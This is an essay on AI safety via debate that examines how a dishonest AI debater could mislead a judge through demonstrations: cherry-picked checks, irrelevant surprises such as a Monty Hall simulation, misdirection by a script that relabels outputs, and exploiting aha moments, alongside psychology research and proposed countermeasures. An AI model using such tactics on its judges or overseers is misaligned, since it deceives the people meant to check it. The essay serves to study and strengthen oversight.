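# Misleading demonstrations by dishonest debaters in AI debate

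## How a debate works when the debaters can run checks

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for their supervisors to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method in which a system earns a reward for winning, with the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win. In some versions, the debaters can also run checks, which are tests whose results the judge can verify. Checks are a strong means of changing the judge's beliefs, so an honest debater can use them to correct a mistaken belief and a dishonest debater can use them to create one.

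### The game and its premise

In the simplest form of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

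"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections instead of listing everything that bears on the choice. If each of them raised the best objection it had, how that line ends is evidence about all the lines they left out.

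In the original proposal, debaters can choose what to defend and may even agree. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, so that an honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends a wrong one using whatever persuades the judge. If the honest debater can beat any dishonest one, a system that learns to win should end up honest.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They use a count of prime numbers to show how this could be true. Suppose a debater gives a false figure for the number of primes up to a billion. It must also say how many of them are below half a billion. The count for at least one of the two halves must then be false, and the opponent points to that half. The debaters keep splitting the disputed half in the same way, and after about thirty rounds they are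 arguing over a single number. The judge can then catch the lie with some addition and subtraction and one primality test.

Most disputes can't be checked as neatly as arithmetic. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers support it, and a debater asserts that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the debater has misdescribed at least one sixth of them (2/3 − 1/2). An opponent who draws a paper at random from the alleged supporters has at least a one in four chance, (1/6) ÷ (2/3), of picking a misdescribed one. Ten such draws would all miss at most about 6 percent of the time. The method breaks down if the debater claims a bare majority, such as 50 papers out of 99, because a single misdescribed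 paper would reverse the answer and the opponent would have to check all fifty to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the opponent win outright if it can show that the answer depends on so few papers.

The proposers of the central claim said from the start that whether it holds for real debaters and judges is an empirical question. Li and colleagues recount one serious setback. In 2020, Beth Barnes pointed out that a debater can produce a dishonest argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute. Experimental results are also mixed, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

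### Why the debaters would have checks

*AI safety via debate*, by Irving and colleagues, concludes that at some point the judge has to see something that neither debater can fake. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In one of the paper's games, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters could lie freely about the picture, but each could reveal one pixel, and they could not lie about that pixel. The paper notes that in a similar game between machines, a dishonest player can't falsify a pixel but can choose the pixels most likely to fool the judge.

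A check serves the same purpose as the pixel when the dispute is about what a program does or how an experiment comes out. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described debaters whose reward depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge ends up 75 percent confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. According to Bowman, having to back factual claims with evidence keeps these debaters from making things up. They might provide a link to a scientific paper, or code that a person can run to see whether it produces the output it should.

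*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives an invented exchange in which one debater claims to have an algorithm that reverses the "one way" function on which Bitcoin relies. The second debater replies that the code will either take more than an hour or fail on at least one input from a list, and attaches the list. The first debater attaches the code, it doesn't work, and the second debater wins. Because the second debater chose the inputs, the test was harder to pass than one using inputs chosen by the first.

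Debaters in experiments have begun to use such tools. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gave some debaters, but not the judge, a calculator for school mathematics problems. In the debates over programming problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic could name a specific input on which a program goes wrong, and debate helped when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. The need for checks will grow if debate is used to train an AI agent that carries out AI research inside a company, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes. One of the paper's sample tasks is to improve a technique for making a model unlearn something, and two debaters could hardly settle whether such a technique works unless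 somebody ran it.

### The four steps of a demonstration

A debater can run a check and simply report the result. A demonstration is more elaborate:

1. The judge commits to a prediction of what the check will show.
2. The debater, or someone else, runs the check.
3. The judge sees the result.
4. The debater says what follows from it for the disputed claim.

If the judge commits to a prediction and the result contradicts it, the debater gets to explain why just when the judge most wants an explanation.

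Science teachers have used nearly the same sequence for decades under the name predict-observe-explain. Joyce (2006), in *Predict, Observe, Explain (POE)*, credits it to a 1992 book by Richard White and Richard Gunstone, but Gunstone and White (1981), in *Understanding of gravity*, had already traced the procedure to work at the University of Pittsburgh in 1979. Gunstone and White tried it on first-year physics students at Monash University in Australia, who had to predict what would happen in a physical situation, watch it happen, and explain any discrepancy.

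A fuller version appears in TU Delft's *Predict Explain Observe Explain*, a guide for physics teachers. The teacher holds a large stone and a small one and explains the plan to everybody. Students write down which stone will land first and why, and many pick the large one. The teacher drops both. Each student then writes down what they observed before any discussion, since students otherwise adjust their observations to fit what they hear. The class looks for an explanation only after that.

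This is safe in a classroom because the teacher knows the right answer, wants the class to reach it, and has picked a case that illustrates it fairly. In the TU Delft version, the teacher also asks which objects do *not* land together, and drops a sheet of paper to introduce air resistance. A teacher who wanted the class to believe that heavy things always fall faster could drop a book and a loose sheet of paper and stop there, and every student would have seen a genuine result. A dishonest debater is rewarded for winning, so it has no reason to go on to the next case.

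Joyce advises teachers who use the method often to include some unsurprising demonstrations, because students otherwise start looking for the trick. A judge in a debate has better reason than a student to look for one. It is hard to say how often the judge would find it, because nobody seems to have published an experiment in which AI debaters stage misleading demonstrations. Most of the relevant evidence, including the experiments on how much a failed prediction changes people's minds, comes from other settings and applies only by analogy.

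### Why an honest debater needs the method

An honest debater needs checks because true answers don't always look true. People suffer from belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by its logic, and *AI safety via debate* lists this among the reasons debate might fail. A dishonest debater can open with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, and the honest debater then has to argue against that belief.

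Some researchers have sought out such cases. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI on how a non-expert evaluator can get correct answers from experts. Their debates were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, many from the book *Thinking Physics*, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023).

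If the judge strongly feels that an honest debater's conclusion must be wrong, the judge will weigh every argument for it against that feeling. The debater can instead ask the judge to predict the result of a check, and then run the check. *A topic in teaching science*, on the website Science-Education-Research, recommends the classroom version of this method for topics where students' intuitions are strong and mistaken, because a prediction makes the mismatch with the result more noticeable. A recorded prediction also makes it harder for the judge to decide afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

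### A running example

Suppose a delivery company keeps an archive of 10,000 past loading jobs. Each job is a list of parcels and a number of vans, and the question is whether the parcels fit. An exact program searches until it has found an arrangement that fits or ruled them all out, so it is always right, but it takes about an hour per job. A fast program uses a shortcut, answers within a second, and is sometimes wrong. The debaters dispute whether the two programs agree on most of the archived jobs. Both debaters have had enough computing time to compare the programs on every job. The same comparison would take the judge more than a year, and the judge has only a few hours.

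The judge expects the fast program to fail, especially on jobs that look hard, where many small parcels bring the vans close to their weight limit.

In the case where the judge is wrong, the programs agree on 9,600 of the 10,000 jobs, including most of the ones that look hard. With so many small parcels, there are a huge number of ways to load the vans, so a shortcut has a good chance of finding one that works. The honest debater asks the judge to choose a hard-looking job and predict whether the programs will agree. The judge predicts that they will disagree, but they agree. The debater then explains that this is because there are so many possible arrangements, and a judge who would have dismissed the explanation before the check now has some reason to take it seriously.

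The result of one job gives the judge some reason to believe a claim about most jobs, but not proof. One failed job could settle whether the fast program is *always* right. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which deals with AI systems that verify code, states that a legal input that breaks a program establishes a failure, while not finding one does not establish that the program is correct. No single job can prove or disprove a claim about most jobs, so the judge has to treat the job on the screen as a sample of the others.

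If the programs instead agree on only 3,000 of the 10,000 jobs, the debater who defends the fast program is the dishonest one. It can still stage a demonstration in which the judge's prediction fails, and it may not need to say anything false about the result. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who may make only correct claims still choose which ones to present, in what order, and how to frame them. They are concerned about a debater that wins on the merits and uses this freedom for some hidden purpose, but a dishonest debater can use it to win.

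One way a dishonest debater can mislead is to run an *unrepresentative check*, a genuine check picked because its result differs from what most comparable checks would show. The debater looks through the 3,000 jobs on which the programs agree, finds one that looks hard, and runs it. Li and colleagues mention the equivalent in research, calculating hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then analyzing the most surprising one.

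The debater can also use a demonstration unrelated to the programs to produce an *irrelevant surprise*, an unexpected result that is about equally likely whether the disputed claim is true or false. For example, it asks the judge to predict the odds in the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle that most people get wrong, and runs a simulation that shows the judge was mistaken. It then dismisses the judge's doubts about the fast program as more of the same bad intuition.

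*Misdirection* means steering what the judge attends to, remembers or infers so that the judge misses the real cause of a result. The debater tells the judge to watch the two answers as they appear, while its script runs the exact program and prints that answer under the fast program's name. The judge, who would have had to wait an hour for the exact answer anyway, sees the two outputs match.

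## How strongly a failed prediction changes a person's mind

A dishonest debater could run any of these checks without asking the judge for a prediction. Asking helps the debater only if making a wrong prediction changes the judge's mind more than seeing the result alone would. Physics teachers and psychologists have measured that difference in students, children and paid online volunteers. They mostly find that predicting first increases the effect, though often not by much, and in one study of children it made no difference.

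### Predicting before a classroom demonstration

Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom Demonstrations*, used seven demonstrations in a Harvard introductory physics course for 133 premedical students. Each week, some of the course's small sections watched the demonstration and heard the instructor explain it, some recorded a prediction first, some recorded a prediction and also discussed the result among themselves before the explanation, and some never saw the demonstration. The sections swapped roles from week to week. At the end of the semester, the students took a test on what would happen in the same seven situations and why.

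| What students did in class | Right outcome on the test | Right explanation | Class time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | none |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Watching barely improved understanding, which rose only from 22 to 24 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. When students spent two extra minutes predicting, the figure rose to 30 percent. Only 26 percent of the predictions in those sections were right, so most of these students saw their own prediction fail.

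Crouch and colleagues compared each group with students who had seen no demonstration. A debate judge sees the check whether or not they predict its result, so the relevant comparison is between students who predicted and students who only watched. Those who predicted scored seven percentage points higher on outcomes and six points higher on explanations. With roughly 200 answers in each group, gaps of that size could be due to chance. A simple test on the published figures, treating every answer as independent, gives p-values of about 0.12 and 0.18.

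The gaps were wider when the demonstrations targeted mistakes that students commonly make. In one of these, a lens projects an image of a light bulb onto a screen, and the instructor covers the top half of the lens with a card. The whole image stays and gets fainter, but students commonly expect half of it to vanish. A 2006 talk by Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, also called *Classroom Demonstrations*, gave results for three such demonstrations. Students who had only watched explained them correctly 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for students who had predicted first. These figures come from only 41 and 31 answers, respectively. Still, a debater who wants a prediction to fail would choose its checks much as these teachers chose their demonstrations, by looking for cases that most people get wrong.

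Making a prediction may help even when the prediction is right. Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2013), in *Role of physics lecture demonstrations in conceptual learning*, asked students what they had seen, both right after a demonstration and several weeks later. About one report in five contradicted what had happened. Students who had made a prediction were roughly 20 percent more likely to observe the demonstration correctly, whether or not their prediction was right. People who commit to an answer seem to watch more closely. If so, a debater gains something from asking the judge for a prediction even when the judge predicts correctly.

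### The size of the error

*The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* (Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman, 2021) examined how much beliefs change after large and small prediction errors. Participants rated how strongly they believed 36 statements, some politically charged and some neutral. One group then guessed a figure related to each statement and immediately learned the true one, while a control group only read the figures. Everyone then rated the statements again. The first study had 704 participants, and the second repeated it with 1,073 people chosen to match the US census.

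In both studies, the amount people changed their beliefs increased linearly with the error in their guesses. People who made large errors also changed their beliefs more than people who read the evidence without guessing. This was true of Democrats and Republicans, and of every kind of statement.

Dolan (2021), in *Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction errors helps to change false beliefs*, gives an example from Vlasceanu. People who believe that the US justice system is fair to racial minorities are asked how many times more likely an African American is than a white American to go to prison for a similar crime. They are then told the answer, which is five. A person who guessed two will change their mind more than a person who guessed four.

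That is partly reasonable, because the answer is more surprising to the person who guessed two. It also complicates the comparison with the control group, because experimenters can't randomly assign large errors. People who guess badly probably know less about the subject, and they might have changed their minds more than average even if they had only read the figure. Some of the extra change may therefore come from differences that existed before they guessed, and not from the guessing.

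The debater has some control over the size of the judge's error. When the judge predicts whether the two van-loading programs will agree, the answer is yes or no, so the size of the error depends on how sure the judge was. If the programs agree, a judge who was 95 percent sure they would disagree will be more surprised than one who was 60 percent sure. The debater can therefore pick the job that looks most hopeless for the fast program but that the program can handle, and could even use its opening statement to agree with the judge about how hard such jobs are.

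### Whether surprise is what changes the belief

A study can isolate the effect of predicting more cleanly by showing everyone the same evidence and varying only when they commit to an answer. Theobald and Brod (2021), in *Tackling Scientific Misconceptions*, did this with 94 children aged six to nine at a natural history museum in Germany. Many children think that a heavier object pushes aside more water when it is held under, although only the object's size matters. The children saw pairs of spheres on a screen and learned which one pushed aside more water. Half predicted the answer before seeing it, and the other half saw the answer and then said what they would have predicted.

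On pairs where going by weight gives the wrong answer, the children who predicted first improved from 33 percent correct before the lesson to 97 percent after it, while those who answered afterwards improved from 36 to 87 percent. In a further test with cubes and new sets of spheres, the children who predicted first scored 86 percent and the others 74 percent, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.56). Committing to a prediction helped, but the children who didn't do so still improved by 51 points, compared with 64 for those who did, so about four fifths of the improvement would apparently have happened anyway.

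Theobald and Brod also filmed the children's pupils, which widen briefly when something surprises a person. Pupils widened at unexpected answers only in the children who had predicted first. The more a child's pupils widened after a mistake, the more likely that child was to get the next misleading pair right. This fits the idea that surprise helps change the belief, though Theobald and Brod concede that making a prediction might cause both the surprise and the learning, without the surprise causing the learning.

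In an earlier experiment, Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children*, asked 51 children aged nine to twelve which of two European countries had more inhabitants. The children's pupils also widened when a prediction failed, but they learned no more by predicting than by giving their answer after seeing the result. In both conditions, they ended up placing the countries about one rank closer to the correct order. The children nevertheless thought they had learned slightly more by predicting.

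In a second task the same children tried to remember the results of real football matches. When they had predicted first, they recalled 38 percent of the results that fitted their expectations and 21 percent of those that didn't. Children who knew more about the teams did worse on the unexpected results. Those who did better on them had also scored well on a test of holding back an automatic response, such as pressing the button on the same side as a picture when the rule is to press the opposite one.

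Brod and colleagues suggest that children need this kind of self-control to learn from being wrong. Age can't fully explain the difference, since the children at the museum were younger and did benefit. Perhaps the material matters more. One simple rule explains every pair of spheres, whereas populations and football scores are separate facts, so being surprised by one teaches a person little about the next. If that's right, a failed prediction changes a person's mind most when a simple explanation for it is available, and in a demonstration the debater supplies one.

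There is some evidence that adults who find a correction more surprising are more likely to change their minds, even if they made no prediction. Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, had 95 undergraduates read short texts that corrected common errors about science and rate how surprising each text was. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale was associated with nearly three times the odds that a student gave up the error. How confusing the student found the text made no difference.

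### How people hold on to a wrong belief

People often see their expectation fail and keep the belief behind it. Theobald and Brod cite decades of research in which learners treat contrary evidence as an exception, and either ignore it or adjust their belief only slightly. They also cite experiments in which children changed their minds only if they couldn't explain the evidence away. Boeltzig, Siestrup and colleagues (2026) describe a theory from memory research that would make people more likely to keep their belief after a big surprise. In that theory, a moderate error updates an existing memory, while a very large one creates a separate memory. This seems to conflict with Vlasceanu and colleagues' finding that belief change rises steadily with the size of the error, although they measured beliefs and the theory concerns memories of events.

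A judge who sees the fast program succeed on a hard-looking job can respond in the same way, by deciding that the job was odd. The judge is right to treat it as an exception unless the programs agree on most jobs, in which case the judge is being stubborn and the honest debater loses a point. This reluctance to learn from one surprise frustrates teachers, but it would protect a judge against a dishonest demonstration.

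People can also misremember a demonstration as confirming what they already thought. One of the Harvard demonstrations used a plank resting on a scale at each end, with a metal block on top. The scales show the same weight when the block sits in the middle, but when the instructor moves it over the right-hand scale, that scale carries all of it and the other reads zero. At the end of the semester, one student claimed that the block's position made no difference, writing, "As demonstrated in lecture, both scales will read 10N." This is less of a danger in a debate, where the judge can look back at a written record of the prediction and the result.

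Some people correct their mistaken beliefs less readily than others. In *Closed-minded cognition*, Sinclair, Stanley and Seli (2020) showed two groups of American adults, 123 and 155 people, 120 statements, 80 of which were popular myths, such as that salt makes water boil faster. Participants marked each statement true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then learned the answer. The researchers retested them on half of the statements that day and on the rest a week later. People who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for order, strong leaders and established norms, corrected fewer of their errors. On the same-day test, they did especially badly at correcting errors they had been fairly or very sure about. People who scored high on a scale of open-minded thinking corrected more of their errors.

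Political conservatism itself made no difference. It also made very little difference in a later project, where researchers with opposing views on the question designed the tests together. According to PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers*, a sizeable increase in conservatism or extremism (one standard deviation) changed belief updating by less than 1.5 points on a 200-point scale. Someone choosing judges for a debate would learn little from the candidates' politics and more from how they treat evidence against their own views.

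After a week, the participants in Sinclair and colleagues' study had slipped back toward believing many of the myths, including ones they had believed most firmly. Mason and Geller's students also relapsed a little. They accepted 63 percent of the errors before reading, 31 percent right afterwards, and 37 percent two weeks later. Relapse matters a good deal to a teacher, who wants the lesson to last, but less to a dishonest debater, who only needs the judge to stay convinced until the verdict.

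### True conclusions from trusted experimenters

Like the physics teacher with the two stones, the experimenters in all of these studies wanted people to reach the right answer, and the participants had good reason to trust them. Sinclair and colleagues told participants that the feedback would be accurate, and they note that people might learn less from a source they doubt. A judge knows that at least one debater may be lying, which could weaken the effect of a demonstration. But perhaps it would not weaken it by much, since the judge can verify the result of the check and might then also trust the debater's explanation of it.

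A true conclusion may also be easier to demonstrate than a false one. The children at the museum saw sixteen misleading pairs of spheres, and all of them fit the same rule because the rule is correct. Someone teaching a false rule would have to avoid the cases that contradict it. The experiments on children and physics students therefore can't show whether predicting first would teach a falsehood equally well.

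The closest thing to a test is research on global warming in which people estimate a statistic and then see the true figure. Ranney and Clark (2016) found that representative statistics made people more inclined to accept that the planet is warming. Accurate but cherry-picked figures, such as a cooling of 0.2 degrees Fahrenheit between 1940 and 1975, had the opposite effect and also made people rate their own knowledge of global warming lower. So accurate feedback can push people away from the truth when it is selected misleadingly, although these results don't show how much the estimating contributed. In a later experiment by Ranney's group, people who saw a mixture of representative and misleading statistics became more convinced of global warming, which suggests that an honest debater may be able to counter misleading figures with representative ones.

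Correcting the record may not undo all of the damage. In a doctoral thesis, Razi reports that people kept learning from feedback that the experimenter had explicitly marked as false. They also learned more from feedback that agreed with them than from feedback that didn't, which is one more reason to expect a single failed prediction to have a limited effect.

All of the participants in these experiments were human, but many judges in AI debate will be AI models. Theobald and Brod favour an explanation in which a burst of physical arousal draws attention to the unexpected result, and there is no obvious reason for a language model to have anything like it. In the 2026 study, debate corrected human judges but not weaker AI ones, which is another reason not to assume that the two react alike. An experimenter could easily repeat the museum experiment with an AI judge by giving it the same check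 in two separate runs, asking for its prediction before the result in one and after it in the other, and comparing the verdicts.

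## Surprising results that have no bearing on the question

In nearly all of the studies so far, the surprising fact bore directly on the belief it changed. The spheres at the museum tested the children's rule about weight, and the statistics that people guessed concerned the statements they had rated. A debater can also surprise the judge with a fact about something other than the disputed claim. In the Monty Hall demonstration, the judge learns something true about a game show and then thinks differently about vans. To tell whether that change is justified, the judge has to ask how likely the result would have been if the disputed claim were false.

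### How far a result should move a belief

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

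Suppose the judge gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that the two van-loading programs agree on most jobs. For simplicity, suppose the judge considers only two possibilities, that the programs agree on 9,600 of the 10,000 jobs or that they agree on 3,000. Somebody draws a job at random, and the programs agree on it. This result had a 96 percent chance if the claim is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false, so the judge multiplies the odds by 96/30, or 3.2. The odds rise to 3.2 to 4, a probability of 44 percent. A second random job with the same result would raise the probability to 72 percent. If the programs had disagreed on the first job, the judge would have multiplied the odds by 4/70 instead, and the probability would have dropped from 20 percent to a little over 1 percent.

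A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave the judge's belief unchanged.

### Surprise without relevance

How surprising a result is depends on a different number, the probability the judge gave it beforehand. The judge in this example thought the programs had a 43 percent chance of agreeing on the first job, so their agreement can't have been very surprising. It should still more than double the judge's confidence in the claim.

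The Monty Hall demonstration, by contrast, gives a surprising result that has no bearing on the claim about the programs. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Most people think swapping makes no difference, but it wins two times in three. A judge who expects swapping to win about 500 of 1,000 simulated games will see it win about 667, which would be almost impossible if swapping made no difference. But the simulation would give the same result whether the programs agree on most of the jobs or on hardly any. Its likelihood ratio for the claim about the programs is therefore 1, and the judge should still give that claim a probability of 20 percent.

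People can easily confuse surprise with a reason to change their minds, because in ordinary learning the two tend to go together. *Learning From Surprise* (Munnich and Ranney, 2019) treats surprise as a signal of how hard new information is to explain. *Predicting Learning* (Colantonio, Bascandziev and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier modelling of the children in the museum experiment linked their pupil responses after a prediction to Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of beliefs shifts. Every pair of spheres was relevant to the rule the children were learning, so any pair that surprised them also gave them a reason to change their minds.

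Munnich and Ranney also list surprises that should not change a person's beliefs: anomalous cases, misunderstandings, and deceptions. The Monty Hall result is none of these, because it is genuine and typical, and the judge may understand it. If the opponent disputes the simulation, the judge can verify that the simulation is right, so the opponent has to accept the result and dispute the conclusion that the dishonest debater draws from it.

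### When a failure elsewhere should count

The debater can reply that the simulation was meant as evidence about the judge, not about vans, and that the judge was confident but wrong about the doors and is now equally confident about the programs. This argument deserves an answer, since the judge's only evidence against the claim so far is their own intuition.

Some made-up numbers show when the argument works. The judge is 80 percent sure that their intuition is reliable, meaning right 90 percent of the time. If it is unreliable, it is right half the time. The judge's intuition is that the claim is false, and they have no other reason to lean either way. The chance that their intuition is right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the judge initially gives the claim an 18 percent chance of being true.

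Now somebody draws an unrelated question at random, and the judge gets it wrong. A reliable intuition fails on such a question 10 percent of the time and an unreliable one 50 percent of the time. The odds that the judge's intuition is reliable therefore fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, a probability of 44 percent. The claim's probability is now 0.44 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.5, or 32 percent. The judge was right to take the claim more seriously after the failure, even though it had nothing to do with vans.

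The calculation changes if the debater picked the question. Suppose they picked a puzzle that 95 percent of people with reliable intuition and 97 percent of everyone else fail. The judge's failure is then almost no evidence of which group the judge belongs to, so the probability of the claim should stay at about 18 percent.

| What the judge has seen | Chance that their intuition is reliable | Chance that the claim is true |
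| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 80% | 18% |
| They fail a randomly drawn question | 44% | 32% |
| They get a randomly drawn question right | 88% | 15% |
| They fail a puzzle that nearly everyone fails | 80% | 18% |
| They fail a question that was equally likely to be random or such a puzzle | 74% | 20% |

A randomly drawn question can also backfire on the debater, because the judge will probably answer it correctly, and the claim's probability then drops to 15 percent. A debater that wants to be sure of a failed prediction will avoid random questions, and a judge who knows this should be suspicious of any question the debater supplies. As the last row shows, an even chance that the debater picked a trap cancels most of the effect, because the failure is itself evidence that the question was a trap. Even a 10 percent suspicion would limit the claim's probability to 27 percent instead of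 32.

Trick questions are easy to find. In *Insight with stumpers*, Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022) studied riddles that lead people to a plausible but wrong answer, and published data on how people respond to 25 of them. A debater could pick a riddle from such a list without knowing anything about the judge.

Unrelated failures can also raise the judge's confidence in the claim only so far. It rises to 44 percent if the judge fails a second random question and to 49 percent after a third, but it can never pass 50, because a judge who has lost all trust in their intuition has no reason to believe the claim either true or false. Relevant evidence has no such limit. Two randomly drawn jobs on which the programs agree would take the same judge from 18 percent to 69. If a judge goes from doubting a claim to believing it after a run of unrelated puzzles, something other than the puzzles' evidence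 has persuaded them.

The model favours the debater by wrongly treating a person's reliability as the same across all subjects. Someone can be hopeless at probability puzzles and very good at judging what fits in a van. The less related two skills are, the less even a randomly drawn failure at one should count against the other.

### Feelings of insight that spill over

The demonstration may also influence the judge in a way that has little to do with argument. When the debater explains why swapping doors wins, the judge may have an "aha" moment, a sudden feeling of pleasure and certainty. Several experiments suggest that this certainty can carry over to another claim the person is considering at the time.

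Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, had 300 people judge statements that each contained a scrambled word. Warren (2019) describes the design in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*. Half of the 26 statements were false, such as one that placed the Cocos Islands, an Australian territory, in Indonesia, with "Indonesia" scrambled. Participants had 20 seconds to solve each anagram before they saw the answer, and they solved about 60 percent. Solving an anagram is no evidence that the statement is true, but participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was strongest when they reported an aha moment (d = 0.629, a medium-sized difference).

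In a larger project, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tried the same thing with beliefs that are hard to prove or disprove, such as that free will is an illusion. They asked people to rate 15 such claims from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). Those who had anagrams gave an average rating of 7.21 when they reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. In a repeat of the experiment with a second sample, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. The gap is less than one point in both samples, though in the first the averages fall just above and just below the middle of the scale.

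The weakness of these comparisons is that people reported the aha moment after rating the claim, so finding a claim convincing might have made them more likely to report one. The experiment also had a control group that read the same claims without anagrams and gave lower ratings overall, 5.75 against 6.62 in the first sample. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who reported aha moments on none or all of them. Those exclusions removed 247 of the first 1,500 people and could only affect the group with anagrams, so the two groups were no longer quite alike.

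A second experiment in the 2022 paper dealt with this by giving everyone anagrams. When people solved an anagram that completed the claim, their average rating of the claims was 6.94. When they solved the anagram first and saw the claim ten seconds later, it was 5.98, about the same as for people who rated all the claims before solving any anagrams (5.90). Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the insight and the claim have to coincide. However, the delayed group also solved the anagram outside the sentence, so either the delay or the separation could have removed the effect.

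The difference matters for debate because a Monty Hall simulation is also separate from the claim it is supposed to support. If separation removes the effect, the debater gains nothing from the judge's aha moment. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* (Peynircioğlu, Wong and Tatz, 2026) provides some evidence that it doesn't. In the study, 64 students studied a list of words, then said whether each word in a test had been on it. Before each test word, they either copied out an unrelated word or solved an anagram of one. They answered "yes" 65.1 percent of the time after an anagram that gave them an aha moment, 55.9 percent after one that didn't, and 56.2 percent after copying. After an aha moment, they accepted more of both the words they had studied and the words they hadn't, so they were readier to say yes but no better at telling the two apart.

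However, this was a test of memory, and judging whether a word looks familiar is very different from judging a claim about software. As in the other studies, the students reported their aha moments after answering, and Peynircioğlu and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may have influenced those reports rather than the reverse. They also note that an earlier experiment by Dougal and Schooler found no carry-over from unrelated anagrams. On this evidence, an aha moment probably does raise belief in a claim when it comes from working out the claim's own wording, but it is much less certain that it would do so after a demonstration on a different subject.

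The judge wouldn't have to solve the puzzle to have an aha moment. *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (Wiley and Miller, 2026) reviews studies in which people reported aha moments when shown an answer they had failed to find. People can also have them about wrong answers. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) reliably produced such false insights in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* by getting people to think about a topic and then giving them anagrams that looked like words connected with it. The false insights felt weaker than true ones, however.

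Telling the judge to be careful may not help much. In *The illusion of insight* (2023), Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues warned some of their 255 participants about these misleading anagrams. A simple warning made no difference, and a detailed explanation of how the trick worked reduced false insights only slightly.

McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Aha! Glow* that, across many types of puzzle, answers that arrive with an aha moment are more likely to be correct. They also reanalysed diaries in which writers and physicists rated their own ideas for creativity on a seven-point scale. Six months later, the writers had lowered their ratings of ideas that came with an aha moment from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists had raised theirs from 3.98 to 4.45. This suggests that an aha moment is a better guide on problems with a definite answer. A judge who suddenly sees why switching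 doors wins has probably understood the Monty Hall problem, and goes wrong only if they feel equally certain about the debater's next claim.

### Asking for two forecasts

Because warnings are a weak safeguard, each debater should write down, before anyone runs the check, what result it expects if the disputed claim is true and what it expects if the claim is false. If the expected result is the same either way, the check cannot decide the claim.

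For the Monty Hall simulation, the forecasts match. Swapping will win about two thirds of the games if the programs agree on most jobs, and about two thirds if they don't. The judge can still watch the simulation, but they know in advance that it should leave the claim where it was. For a randomly drawn job the forecasts differ, and if the debaters give probabilities the judge can work out the likelihood ratio from them. (If a debater has picked the job from many after seeing the results, the forecasts have to take that into account.)

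The debaters won't always agree on the forecasts. "The claim is false" covers everything from programs that never agree to programs that agree on exactly half the jobs, and a debater defending the claim would like the judge to imagine the first case, in which even one agreement would be impossible. The judge should therefore let each debater give the forecast for its own side. If the opponent says that the programs agree on 49 percent of the jobs, then one agreement on a random job has a ratio of 0.96/0.49, or about 2, instead of 3.2. If one debater insists that a result is decisive while the other expects the same result either way, they can argue about its relevance before the judge sees it.

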